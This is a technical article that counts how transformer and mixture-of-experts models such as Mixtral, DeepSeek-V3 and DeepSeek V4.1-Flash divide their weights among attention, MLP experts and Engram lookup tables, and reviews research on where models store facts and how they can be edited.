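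Eight complete copies of Mistral 7B would have 57.9 billion weights. Mixtral has 46.7 billion because it keeps one copy of the attention layers and embedding tables instead of eight, and each copy has 1.6 billion weights. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) also gives 46.7 billion, and Jiang and colleagues round Mixtral's stored and active totals to 47 and 13 billion.

Mixtral stores 6.4 times as many weights as Mistral 7B and uses 1.8 times as many per token. Almost all of the increase in active weights comes from using two experts per token instead of one. With one expert per token, the active count would be nearly the same as Mistral 7B's, no matter how many experts the model stored.

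The arithmetic needed per token depends on the number of active weights, while the memory needed depends on the number stored. Mixtral uses less than a fifth as many weights per token as Llama 2 70B, but it needs enough memory for all 47 billion of its weights. On MMLU, a test of questions in 57 subjects, Mixtral scored 70.6% and Llama 2 70B scored 69.9%.

The active count also understates how much a busy server has to read from memory. Tokens from different texts go to different experts, so a batch of tokens uses far more of the model than any single token does. If experts were chosen at random, eight tokens would together use about 90% of the experts in a Mixtral block.

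### Narrower experts, and one for every token

DeepSeek-V3 has many more experts than Mixtral, and they are much narrower. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains the idea as splitting each expert into several smaller ones and activating proportionally more of them. This increases the number of possible expert combinations without changing the stored or active parameter counts, except for a larger router. Mixtral has 28 ways to pick two experts out of eight. If each of its experts were split into four, there would be 10.5 million ways to pick eight out of 32.

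DeepSeek also gives each MoE layer a shared expert, which processes every token regardless of the router. Raschka, in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, thinks this probably helps because the model then needs to learn common patterns only once, which leaves the other experts room to learn more specialized ones.

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 61 blocks of width 7,168. Fifty-eight of them each have 256 routed experts and one shared expert, all gated MLPs with a hidden width of 2,048. In each of these blocks, a token passes through the shared expert and eight routed ones. To spread tokens evenly across the routed experts, the model adds a small correction to each one's score when it picks the eight. During training, the correction rises for experts that receive too few tokens and falls for those that receive too many.

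The first three blocks have an ordinary MLP instead. A configuration file on Hugging Face lists the MLP's hidden width as 18,432, which is nine times 2,048, so every block uses 396 million MLP weights per token.

### Compressed attention

DeepSeek-V3 uses multi-head latent attention, which compresses the keys and values of all the heads into one short vector ("latent" here means compressed). The formula for shared keys doesn't apply to it, because that formula is for attention in which groups of heads share keys and values.

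For each token, one matrix reduces the vector of 7,168 numbers to 512, which the model keeps in its cache. Two more matrices expand those 512 into separate keys and values for each of the 128 heads. An additional key of 64 numbers, shared by all heads, carries the token's position. Queries go through a similar bottleneck of 1,536 numbers. The table includes the position parts with the matrices they belong to.

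| Matrix | From width | To width | Weights per block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query compression | 7,168 | 1,536 | 11.0 million |
| Query expansion | 1,536 | 24,576 | 37.7 million |
| Key-value compression | 7,168 | 576 | 4.1 million |
| Key-value expansion | 512 | 32,768 | 16.8 million |
| Attention output | 16,384 | 7,168 | 117.4 million |
| Total | | | 187.1 million |

The main purpose of compressed attention is to shrink the cache. Each token adds 576 numbers per block, or 35,136 across all blocks. Llama 3 8B adds 65,536, so DeepSeek-V3 caches about half as much per token despite having roughly 80 times as many weights. Raschka cites experiments with DeepSeek-V2 in which compressed attention predicted text slightly better than ordinary attention, while grouped-query attention did worse.

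Compression also reduces the number of attention weights, because going through a narrow vector takes fewer weights than using one large matrix. With four full matrices, 128 heads of size 128 would need 470 million weights per block, or 28.7 billion in the whole model. DeepSeek-V3 uses 11.4 billion, nearly two thirds of them in the output matrices, which are the only ones without a bottleneck.

### The full count

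Each expert has 3 × 7,168 × 2,048 weights, or 44.0 million. The configuration file gives a vocabulary of 129,280, and the input and output tables are separate. That is enough to count everything, in billions:

| Part of DeepSeek-V3 | Formula | Stored | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 58 × 256 × 44.0 million (8 active) | 653.91 | 20.43 |
| Shared experts | 58 × 44.0 million | 2.55 | 2.55 |
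| Ordinary MLPs | 3 × 396.4 million | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| Attention | 61 × 187.1 million | 11.41 | 11.41 |
| Routers | 58 × 256 × d | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Input embedding table | 129,280 × d | 0.93 | not counted |
| Output matrix | 129,280 × d | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Total | | 671.03 | 36.62 |

DeepSeek's documentation of the weight files lists 671 billion stored weights and 36.6 billion active ones, including 0.9 billion for the output matrix, so both totals match. DeepSeek earlier gave 36.7 billion active weights, including both vocabulary tables. That must have been a mistake, because counting both tables gives 37.6 billion.

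The DeepSeek-V3 download contains 685 billion parameters, 14 billion more than the main model. DeepSeek says the extra parameters belong to a module that predicts one token further ahead. The main model runs without this module, which has its own complete MoE block.

MLPs hold 657.65 billion of DeepSeek-V3's stored weights (98.0%) and 24.18 billion of its active weights (66.0%). The active share is close to GPT-3's, and each block also uses a similar number of weights per token, with 7.7d² in the MLP and 3.6d² in attention, compared with 8d² and 4d² in GPT-3. However, an MoE block in DeepSeek-V3 stores far more MLP weights than it uses for each token, with 220d² for the same 3.6d² of attention.

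The two-thirds share means little by itself because it depends heavily on how many experts the designers chose to use. With 16 routed experts per token instead of 8, the same stored weights would give an active MLP share of 78%. Without the compression, attention would have more active weights than the MLPs, whose share would fall to 45%. The stored share would be above 95% in either case. Once a model has hundreds of experts, the stored share is high almost regardless of the rest of the design, so it is a poor guide to how the model divides its work.

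### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Muse Spark Open

DeepSeek-V3 uses 5.5% of its weights for each token, against 28% in Mixtral. This is now ordinary. Raschka, in *Percent Active Parameters per Token*, lists 75 MoE models, and about half of them use 5.5% or less. (Some totals leave out large lookup tables, as with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, where the table entries take over part of what experts would otherwise store.)

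Two large open models from autumn 2026 are below that level. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion stored weights and 104 billion active ones, according to Raschka's gallery. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists 816 billion stored weights and 42 billion active ones for Muse Spark Open.

The gallery doesn't list every dimension of these models, but the two totals are enough for an estimate. Nearly all the weights that are stored but not active belong to routed experts that the router did not pick. If a token uses k of E routed experts in each MoE layer, then

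Weights in routed experts ≈ (stored − active) / (1 − k/E)

For DeepSeek-V3 this gives 655 billion, and the actual number is 654 billion. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses 16 of its 896 routed experts for each token, so the routed experts should hold about 2,696/(1 − 16/896), or 2,745 billion weights. Each token uses 1/56 of those, or 49 billion.

| Model | Stored | Active | Routed experts used | Their share of stored weights | Their share of active weights |
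|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 46.7 billion | 12.9 billion | 2 of 8 | 97% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 36.6 billion | 8 of 256 | 97% | 56% |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 42 billion | 8 of 256 | 98% | 59% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 16 of 896 | 98% | 47% |

These are lower limits for the MLP share, since they leave out shared experts and ordinary MLPs. Kimi K3.1 Pro has two shared experts in each MoE layer and one block without routing. Its published totals don't include a breakdown of the other 55 billion active weights between those MLPs and attention. MLPs clearly hold about 98% of the stored weights, but it is unclear whether they hold a half or two thirds of the active ones.

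### Experts that work in a narrower space

Both of these models have latent experts, which apply DeepSeek-V3's method of compressing keys and values to the MLP. In an ordinary MoE layer, each expert takes and returns a vector of width d. With latent experts, a matrix compresses the vector to a smaller width r, the routed experts work at that width, and another matrix expands their combined output back to d. A gated expert with hidden width h then has 3rh weights instead of 3dh.

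Muse Spark Open compresses the expert path from 8,192 to 4,096 numbers, which halves the size of each expert. By the formula above, its routed experts hold about 799 billion weights. With 62 blocks of 256 experts, each expert has 50.3 million weights, which matches the size of an expert with width 4,096 and hidden width 4,096. At the full width of 8,192, the same experts would hold 1.6 trillion weights in total.

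The compression adds two matrices per block, assuming one maps into the narrower space and one maps back. Together they have 67 million weights, and every token uses them. That equals only half a percent of the expert weights stored in the block, but a sixth of the 403 million expert weights that a token uses. Whether these matrices count as part of the MLP is a matter of definition. Including them barely changes the MLP's share of stored weights, but raises its share of active weights in Muse Spark Open from 59% to 69%.

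Designers can use the savings to add more experts. In NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose width is 4,096, the routed experts work with 1,024 numbers, a quarter of the width, and each token uses 22 of 512 experts. The shared expert keeps the full width. An open model from the Marin project also has narrower routed experts, at half width, and two shared experts at full width. In such models, estimating the number of active weights requires knowing how wide the experts are as well as how many each token uses.

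### Inkling 2 Mini, which uses some weights three times

The models described so far use each active weight once per token, but some 2026 models run the same layers repeatedly. Raschka's gallery describes Inkling 2 Mini, released in November, as an MoE model with 24 distinct layers. The first six and last six run once and the middle twelve run three times, so a token passes through 6 + 3 × 12 + 6 = 48 layers.

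It therefore takes three numbers to describe the model's size:

- 26.4 billion stored weights
- 3.4 billion distinct active weights
- 5.4 billion uses of a weight per token

The last two differ by the two additional passes through the middle layers. Running twelve layers twice more adds 24 layer runs and 2.0 billion uses, or about 83 million per layer. Twenty-four layers of that size also account for 2.0 billion of the distinct weights. The remaining 1.4 billion or so must be in parts that the model uses once, chiefly the vocabulary tables.

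Each MoE layer uses 8 of 128 experts. If all 24 layers have experts, the routed experts hold about 93% of the stored weights and 45% of the distinct active weights, and account for 57% of weight uses. Their share of uses is higher than their share of distinct active weights because the loop repeats experts and attention but not the vocabulary tables. If the router picks different experts on each pass, a token may use more than 3.4 billion distinct weights, which would change the 45% figure.

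Repeating the same layers saves storage for weights but not for the cache, because each pass produces new keys and values. The gallery lists 192 kibibytes of cache per token, which is what 48 separate layers with eight key-value heads of size 128 would need, and twice what 24 such layers would need.

Other developers also reuse layers, in models of different sizes. GLM-5.4, with about 750 billion weights, runs 28 of its 78 layers twice, for 106 layer runs in all. An NVIDIA model with 4 billion weights and no experts has 8 input blocks, a core of 20 blocks that it runs twice, and 8 output blocks, so its 36 distinct blocks give 56 block runs. The number of stored weights still measures how much memory the weights of such models need, but measuring their arithmetic requires counting each weight every time the model uses it.

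### How much computation should go to experts?

The Panda experiments tested which division of weights works best in dense models. MoE models need a different measure, because expert weights take little computation to use but a lot of memory to store. *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) examines how to divide the computation for each token between experts and attention. R is the ratio of expert computation to attention computation, where attention computation includes comparing tokens as well as applying weights.

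Li and colleagues trained models with 100 million to 5 billion stored weights, using 10²¹ operations to train the largest. Every token used three experts, one shared and two routed, out of 17, 33, 65 or 129. For each model size and number of experts, they kept the computation per token constant and varied R from 0.2 to 1.5 by making the attention layers narrower and the experts wider, or the reverse. Depth and the number of heads stayed fixed.

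The loss had a minimum somewhere in the middle, and the best R rose with the training budget. The fitted law is

R* = α × C^β, with α = 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ × a^(−1.23) and β = 0.24 × a^0.21

Here a is the fraction of experts that a token uses, such as 3/17, and C is the computation. In places the paper calls C the computation per token, but with values of that size the law gives ratios far below anything the researchers tested. It makes sense only if C is the total number of operations in training. On that reading, the best ratios are:

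| Training operations | R*, 3 of 17 experts | R*, 3 of 129 experts |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.22 | 1.03 |
| 10²¹ | 1.79 | 1.33 |

So small models should split their computation about evenly, and larger ones should give more to the experts. The shift is faster when the model uses a larger fraction of its experts. Increasing the budget tenfold raises R* by 47% when the model uses 3 of 17 experts, and by 29% when it uses 3 of 129.

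An even split at the smaller budgets is a little surprising because the comparison favors experts. In a model with 129 experts, moving one active weight from attention to the experts removes one stored attention weight and adds 43 stored expert weights. Models with a higher R were therefore much larger, yet past a certain point, using the computation for attention worked better.

The way the researchers chose the best ratio for each budget, described in an appendix, weakens the evidence that R* rises as a power law. They normally took the ratio with the lowest loss. But when that made R* fall as the budget grew, they treated the result as noise and took the second-best ratio instead, provided its loss was within 0.001 of the lowest. They justify this by the common expectation in the industry that attention's share should shrink with more training. That may well be true, but because they replaced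 points that contradicted a rising trend, the results can't independently support it. The highest value in the table, 1.79, is also outside the range they tested.

The paper also fits a formula for the loss itself, and reports that it predicted the results for 129 experts well, although those results were left out of the fit. The printed coefficients cannot be right, because they include a constant of 13.7 to which every other term adds, while a model that guessed at random from the vocabulary of 128,000 tokens would have a loss of only 11.8. The most likely explanation is a misprint, and it does not affect the law for R*, which has its own coefficients.

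Applying the law to DeepSeek-V3 requires a long extrapolation, because the model's training took about 6 × 36.6 billion × 14.8 trillion operations, or 3.2 × 10²⁴, over three thousand times the largest budget in the experiments. With 9 of 257 experts in use, the law gives an R* of 3.4, which would put 77% of the blocks' computation in the MLPs. At a training length of 4,096 tokens, the actual R was about 1.5, or 59%. Either DeepSeek-V3 uses too much computation for attention or the law doesn't hold at that scale. The second seems at least as likely, given the length of the extrapolation and the way the data were selected.

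## Lookup tables in DeepSeek V4.1-Flash

In the large models counted so far, almost every weight is in attention or an MLP. Some large models of 2026 also have big lookup tables, which store vectors for short sequences of tokens rather than for single tokens. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, has 196 billion weights in such tables, called Engram, and 552 billion in the ordinary transformer, or backbone. Because the tables hold 26% of the total, MLPs hold only 73% of all the weights, even though they hold 99% of the backbone.

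### Counting the model

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes a model with 40 blocks of width 5,120. Each block has 384 routed experts and one shared expert, and each token uses six of the routed experts and the shared one. Every expert is a gated MLP with a hidden width of 2,304, so it has 3 × 5,120 × 2,304 weights, or 35.4 million. The model's lookup tables are in Engram, which has two modules of 24 tables each. Each table has about 16 million rows, and each row is a vector of 256 numbers. The counts below are in billions.

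| Part of V4.1-Flash | Formula | Stored | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 40 × 384 × 35.4 million (6 active) | 543.6 | 8.5 |
| Shared experts | 40 × 35.4 million | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Rest of the backbone | by subtraction | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| Engram tables | 2 × 24 × 16 million × 256 | 196.6 | 0.00001 |
| Total | | 748.6 | 16 |

The active column shows the weights used when generating text. While reading a prompt, the model runs only its first 20 blocks for most tokens, which halves the active weights to 8 billion. MLPs hold about 62% of the active weights in both cases.

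The released files match this count. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to running the model, lists 196.6 billion table entries and 557.2 billion expert weights. The 13.6 billion additional expert weights belong to a separate module that drafts several tokens ahead. The tables take up a larger share of the download (38%) than of the weights because they use eight bits per weight, while the routed experts use four.

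### How Engram looks up a phrase

Cheng, Tian and colleagues introduced Engram in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026). They argue that much of a text consists of names and set phrases, and that a transformer wastes several layers of computation on recognizing them. They cite an earlier experiment in which a model took about six layers to get from "Wales" to "Diana, Princess of Wales", a phrase that a table could identify in one step.

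In V4.1-Flash, each Engram module does the following for every token:

1. It replaces the token's number with one shared by equivalent tokens, such as "Apple" and "apple" with a space before it. In Cheng and colleagues' models, this shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 by 23%.
2. It takes the sequences of two, three and four tokens that end at the current one.
3. It turns each sequence into a row number with a hash function, a fixed formula that scrambles the token numbers. It does this eight times per sequence, with a different formula and table each time.
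4. It fetches the 24 rows and joins them end to end, which gives 6,144 numbers.
5. One matrix turns these numbers into a key and another turns them into a value, both as wide as the model. The module compares the key with the token's current vector to compute a gate between 0 and 1.
6. It multiplies the value by the gate and adds the result to the token's vector, which then goes on to the block's attention layer.

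Hashing is necessary because a vocabulary of about 99,000 has nearly 10 billion possible pairs and about 10¹⁵ possible triples, far too many for each to have its own row, so different sequences sometimes share one. Each sequence length has eight tables, and two sequences that share a row in one table will rarely share a row in the others.

The gate is

gate = σ(h·k / √d)

where h is the token's vector, k is the key, both normalized, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A score of 2 gives a gate of 0.88, and a score of −3 gives 0.05. The rows for a phrase are the same wherever it appears, so the gate lets the model ignore them when they don't fit the context or come from a collision. When Cheng and colleagues looked at individual gates, some opened most at the end of names and stock phrases, such as "the Milky Way" and "By the way".

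### Why so large a table costs so little

For each token, the two modules together read 48 rows, or 12,288 numbers out of 196.6 billion. Doubling the number of rows would double the storage without changing how many rows the model reads per token. Fetching a row takes no multiplication.

V4.1-Flash carries four parallel copies of each token's vector from block to block. In the original Engram design, each copy has its own matrix for producing keys, and all four share one matrix for producing values. Five matrices of 6,144 by 5,120 in each module come to about 0.3 billion weights in total, or 2% of the 16 billion active ones.

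The tables can also sit in slower memory. The software can't determine which experts a token needs until the computation reaches their block, but Engram's row numbers depend only on the text. A server can keep the tables in main memory and fetch the rows while the processor works on an earlier block. This is one reason to put the first module in the second block rather than the first.

Cheng and colleagues measured the delay by adding a table of 100 billion weights, kept in main memory, to two dense models. Generation speed fell from 9,032 to 8,858 tokens per second in a model with 4 billion weights and from 6,316 to 6,140 in one with 8 billion, a loss of 2% to 3%. vLLM also recommends keeping V4.1-Flash's tables in main memory on many kinds of servers. On a pair of AMD MI355X processors, for instance, the tables would take up 94 gibibytes on each, too much to fit alongside that processor's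 half of the other weights.

Training is less convenient, because every row that a text uses also needs an update. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes splitting the tables across many processors and replacing the usual optimizer, Adam, with one that keeps less data per weight.

### Giving up 17 experts for a table

A lookup table adds weights but almost no computation, so it could improve a model simply by making it bigger. Cheng and colleagues controlled for this by training two models with 26.7 billion weights each, 3.8 billion of them active. The first was an ordinary mixture of experts with 72 routed experts per block. The second had 55 and used the freed weights for a 5.7-billion-weight Engram memory. Judging by the number of weights moved, the MLPs' share of all weights fell from about 93% to 72%. A third model kept the 55 experts but had 18.5 billion weights in its tables, for a total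 of 39.5 billion.

All three trained on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order. Apart from the loss, the scores are percentages.

| Test | 72 experts | 55 experts and table | 55 experts and larger table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-out text | 1.634 | 1.622 | 1.610 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA (facts about people and things) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
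| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 70.1 | 73.8 | 76.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |

(The paper's abstract gives the MMLU gain as 3.4 points, but the scores differ by 3.0.)

The model with the smaller table beat the ordinary one on every test in the paper. Each design had only one full training run, so small differences on single tests mean little, but a consistent lead across more than 20 tests is hard to attribute to chance.

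The reasoning puzzles improved by 5.0 points, while the two tests of plain factual recall improved by only 1.9 and 0.2, which is odd for a store of facts. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the table does the early layers' work of recognizing phrases, which leaves more layers for everything else. They compared the vectors inside the two models and found that those in layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those in about layer 12 of the ordinary one. The Engram model was also better at finding several items hidden in a long text, with 97.0% correct against 84.2%, perhaps because its attention layers had less local work to do. The explanation is plausible, but similar vectors don't prove that freeing up layers caused the gains in reasoning.

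To find the best division, Cheng and colleagues trained smaller models, with about 5.7 and 9.9 billion weights. They held the total and active weights fixed and varied how they divided the inactive weights, those a token doesn't use, between experts and tables. The loss again followed a U-shaped curve, and at both sizes it was lowest with 20% to 25% of the inactive weights in tables. In the larger models, the lowest loss was 1.711, 0.8% below the 1.725 with experts alone. Even with 60% of the inactive weights in tables, the models did about as well as with none. With a larger share in tables they did worse, since a table can't replace computation that depends on context.

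V4.1-Flash is close to this optimum. Its experts have 535 billion inactive weights and its tables have 197 billion, so the tables hold 27% of the combined total.

### Qwen, LongCat and Gemma

Other developers have chosen quite different proportions.

| Model | Weights in tables | All stored weights | Tables' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 51 billion | 176 billion | 29% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 197 billion | 749 billion | 26% |
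| LongCat-Flash-Lite | over 30 billion | 68.5 billion | at least 44% |
| LongCat-2.0 | 135 billion | 1.6 trillion | 8% |

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, from August 2026, has a core of 125 billion weights and one table layer, near the start of the model. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports that enlarging the tables kept lowering the loss, but benchmark scores leveled off. When the total number of weights was fixed, the split between table weights and other weights that gave the lowest loss did not give the best scores. This is a reason for caution about Cheng and colleagues' curve, which uses only loss. They also found that adding up to 13 billion table weights to a fixed model steadily lowered the loss, but benchmark scores may not have improved as steadily.

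The two LongCat models are from the Chinese company Meituan. *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026) describes the smaller one, which uses about 3 billion weights per token and did better than mixtures of experts of the same total size. *The COUNT* (2026), a paper on a related method, reports LongCat's guidance as one table weight for every backbone weight, far more than Cheng and colleagues' optimum. But the designs differ, since LongCat-Flash-Lite adds its table rows to the token's vector at the input, without a context-dependent gate.

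Meituan unveiled the much larger LongCat-2.0 on June 30, 2026, according to ComfyUI Wiki's *Meituan Open Sources LongCat 2.0* (2026). Meituan's model card, *LongCat-2.0*, says the model uses lookup tables because it already has more inactive expert weights than is ideal. xyzlabs, in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, quotes a stronger claim from the company's blog, that another 135 billion expert weights would have brought negligible gains. If so, developers are drawn to tables partly because adding experts no longer helps much.

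Google's small Gemma 3n models use a simpler table, called per-layer embeddings. Each vocabulary item has an additional vector for every block, and the model fetches the one for the current token. This needs no hashing, and different tokens never share a row, but "Great" gets the same vectors in "Alexander the Great" as anywhere else. The table's size is the vocabulary size times the number of blocks times the length of each vector. A model with 30 blocks, vectors of 256 numbers and Gemma 3 270M's vocabulary of 262,144 would need 2.0 billion weights for the table. A phone can keep these weights in slower memory, as a server can with Engram.

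### Switching the table off

To see what Engram contributes to a trained model, Cheng and colleagues set its output to zero and changed nothing else. On tests of factual knowledge, the model kept 29% to 44% of its original score, with TriviaQA the lowest. On reading comprehension, where the answer is in a passage the model is given, it kept 81% to 93%. They conclude that the table is the model's main store of factual knowledge.

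That conclusion is too strong. The model trained with the table from the start, so its later layers learned to use vectors that include the table's output. Without the table, they receive vectors unlike any in training. Cheng and colleagues say this mismatch could add noise on tasks that mix several abilities, so they concentrate on the two extremes.

The switch-off test measures how much a finished model depends on its table. The ordinary model in the earlier comparison, which never had a table, gives a better idea of how much a table adds. It scored 48.8% on TriviaQA, 96% of the score of the Engram model of the same size. So experts can store nearly as much of this knowledge when they have enough weights and training.

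The reading comprehension results show that the damage is selective, since a model that had broken down entirely would fail there too. The facts may still be stored outside the table. The table might only identify a phrase as a particular person's name, while experts in later blocks supply the facts about that person. Removing the table would then ruin factual recall even though the facts were still in the experts. Questions about a passage would suffer less, because attention can copy the answer from the text. A fairer test would train the model a little longer without the table before measuring again, so that the other layers could adapt.

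### Changing facts through the tables

Another way to study the tables is to write new facts into them. Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, did this with LongCat-Flash-Lite, changing only the rows of its tables. Suppose the model should learn that Alex now works at Lab N instead of Lab M. The method has three steps:

1. The model writes several versions of the prompt, because different wordings before the name lead to different rows.
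2. With every weight fixed, the method searches for a small change to the table's output at the last token of the name that makes the model answer "Lab N" for all the wordings.
3. It spreads that change over the rows that produce the output, solving for all wordings and all facts in a batch at once.

The last step minimizes

‖AU − B‖² + Σ λⱼ‖uⱼ‖²

Here A records which wording uses which rows, U contains the change uⱼ to each row j, and B contains the desired changes in output. The penalty λⱼ is larger for the rows of short or common sequences, since many unrelated texts use them. Suppose the desired change in output is 1 and the output comes from two rows, a rare one with a penalty of 0.01 and a common one with a penalty of 0.09. The rare row then changes by 0.89 and the common one by 0.10.

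Cai and colleagues tested the method on CounterFact, a collection of deliberately false facts. The table gives the percentage of successes after 2,000 edits.

| Method | Edited prompt | New wording | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 9.5 | 11.2 | 86.8 |
| MoEEdit, which changes experts | 99.1 | 67.1 | 63.5 |
| Ordinary training of the rows at the name | 99.0 | 59.1 | 85.2 |
| EngramEdit | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 |

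Both methods that changed rows at the name left unrelated facts almost intact, while MoEEdit did not. This makes sense, because a row affects only texts that contain its sequence or another sequence that shares the row, whereas an expert processes many unrelated tokens. For the same reason, an edit can fail when the fact is worded differently. Half of EngramEdit's failures on new wordings came from the about 2% of wordings that used none of the rows changed for that fact.

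On a second collection, ZsRE, the advantage on unrelated facts disappeared. EngramEdit's score fell from 41.6% to 38.3%, while MoEEdit's rose to 44.4%. Cai and colleagues point out that part of such a rise comes from questions the model previously got wrong, so not all of it reflects better preservation.

The model could also reason with the new facts. When it reasoned step by step, it did nearly three times as well on questions that require combining several facts as it did with the best competing method. When it had to answer these questions at once, it did about as well as after ordinary fine-tuning. Writing out the intermediate steps probably helps because the names then appear in the text, where they trigger the edited rows. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general language tasks, although it got noticeably worse at judging whether two sentences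 mean the same thing.

Cai and colleagues then disabled the changes for one fact at a time. The model mostly stopped giving the new answer for that fact, almost as if they had disabled every edit. Disabling an equal number of changes for other facts had no effect, so each new answer depends on the particular rows changed for that fact.

The edits do not show where the original facts are stored. A strong enough signal from the table could override a fact stored in the experts, and removing that signal would bring back the old answer wherever the fact was stored. Cai and colleagues also edited only LongCat-Flash-Lite. They worked out how to extend the method to gated tables like DeepSeek's, where the model could reduce the effect of an edited row, but they did not test it on one.

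## How many facts attention and MLP weights can store

Experiments with invented facts show that, with enough training, attention weights can store about as much as MLP weights. So although MLPs hold two thirds of GPT-3's weights and 98% of DeepSeek-V3's, this doesn't show that a model's facts are in its MLPs. It would if the model needed nearly all its weights to store what it knows, but no one knows how much of its capacity any large model trained on real text uses.

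### Measuring what a model has memorized

Counting the real-world facts a model has stored is hard because the model can guess some answers and no one knows how often each fact appeared in its training text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided both problems by inventing people and writing short biographies of them. They chose every attribute at random, so a model can learn it only by memorizing it. An attribute with n equally likely values contains log₂ n bits of information.

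| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

(The biographies also mention a city of work, but it follows from the employer and adds no information.)

The model must also learn which of the 160 million possible names exist. For a million people, this adds 7.3 bits per person (log₂ 160), bringing the total to about 55 million bits.

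The number of bits a model has stored follows from its loss, added up over only the words that carry facts. With N people and losses measured in bits, the formula is

Stored bits ≈ N × (log₂ 160,000,000 − name loss + 47.59 − attribute loss)

A model that had memorized no attributes and guessed evenly would have an attribute loss of 47.59 bits, so no attribute information would count as stored. If it had narrowed someone's birth city to two equally likely candidates, it would lack one of the city's 7.64 bits, and the other 6.64 would count as stored. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, apart from small terms, the weights must contain at least as much information as this method counts.

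In the main experiments, each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, mostly in new wording, which the researchers call 1,000 exposures. To check that the models could use what they had memorized, the researchers fine-tuned them to answer questions about half of the people and then asked about the other half. The models answered most of these questions correctly, although models filled to capacity lost some accuracy.

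The parameter count includes only the vocabulary rows that the biographies use, 3,275 out of about 50,000. GPT-2 small therefore has 88 million parameters instead of 124 million, and nearly all of the 88 million are in attention and MLPs.

### Two bits per parameter, even without MLPs

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on datasets describing 10,000 to 10 million people. The models used GPT-2's design with a newer method of encoding positions. At every scale, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Depth and width made little difference, except that models with a single block did slightly worse.

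Models of the same design trained without MLPs also stored about 2 bits per parameter. This is direct evidence that attention layers can store facts, because the vocabulary table is too small to account for the result in all but the smallest models. Without MLPs, a model of a given width and depth has only a third as many block weights, so at the same capacity per parameter it stores about a third as many facts.

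The 2-bit figure is specific to this kind of data and training. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured about 3.6 bits per parameter in GPT-style models trained on random data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 to 0.83 bits per parameter for transformers that memorized random labels. Comparisons between designs are therefore meaningful only within one experiment.

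### Facts that appear a hundred times

With 100 exposures instead of 1,000, the GPT-2 design stored about 1 bit per parameter, and differences between designs became clearer. The table compares each design's capacity per stored parameter with that of the GPT-2 design after the same number of exposures.

| Design | 1,000 exposures | 100 exposures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with smaller MLPs | about the same | about the same |
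| GPT-2 without MLPs | about the same | more than 1.5 times lower |
| Llama, with gated MLPs | about the same, except in tiny models | 1.3 times lower |
| GPT-2 with 32 experts per block | 1.3 times lower | 1.5 times lower |

So MLPs help a model store facts, but mainly by letting it learn them from fewer repetitions, and a small MLP seems to be enough for this. The paper describes the smaller MLPs as reduced "by 1/4", which apparently means to a quarter of their usual size. If so, the hidden width fell from 4d to d and the MLP share of the block weights fell from 67% to 33%, with no noticeable loss of capacity per parameter.

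To find out why the Llama design did worse, Allen-Zhu and Li changed it step by step until it resembled GPT-2. In larger models, replacing the gated MLP with a plain one was the change that mattered. They think gated MLPs are less stable to train and so need more time. The result is compatible with Shazeer's finding that gated MLPs predict ordinary text better, because moderately rare facts are only a small part of what a model needs to predict text.

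Real training text is also much messier than these biographies. In another experiment, seven eighths of the text described a different set of 100 million people, each of whom appeared less than once on average. When the model saw each useful fact 100 times, its capacity for those facts fell by a factor of 20. Marking each useful biography with a special token reduced the drop to a factor of 2. A model can therefore reach two bits per parameter under good conditions, but one trained on web text may store far less.

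### How a matrix stores associations

The theory also allows facts to be in either place. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, start from a single matrix that stores pairs, such as a country and its capital. Each country x has a random vector e of length 1, and its capital has another, u. The matrix is a sum with one term per pair:

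W = Σ uₓeₓᵀ

Multiplying W by France's vector gives the vector for Paris, plus a little of every other capital's vector. The amount of each depends on how much its country's vector overlaps with France's. Two random vectors of width d typically overlap by about 1/√d, or 0.01 when d is 10,000. The model then picks the capital whose vector best matches the result.

In d dimensions, only d vectors can be exactly perpendicular to each other. But small overlaps are tolerable, so a matrix with d² weights can store d² pairs, up to logarithmic factors.

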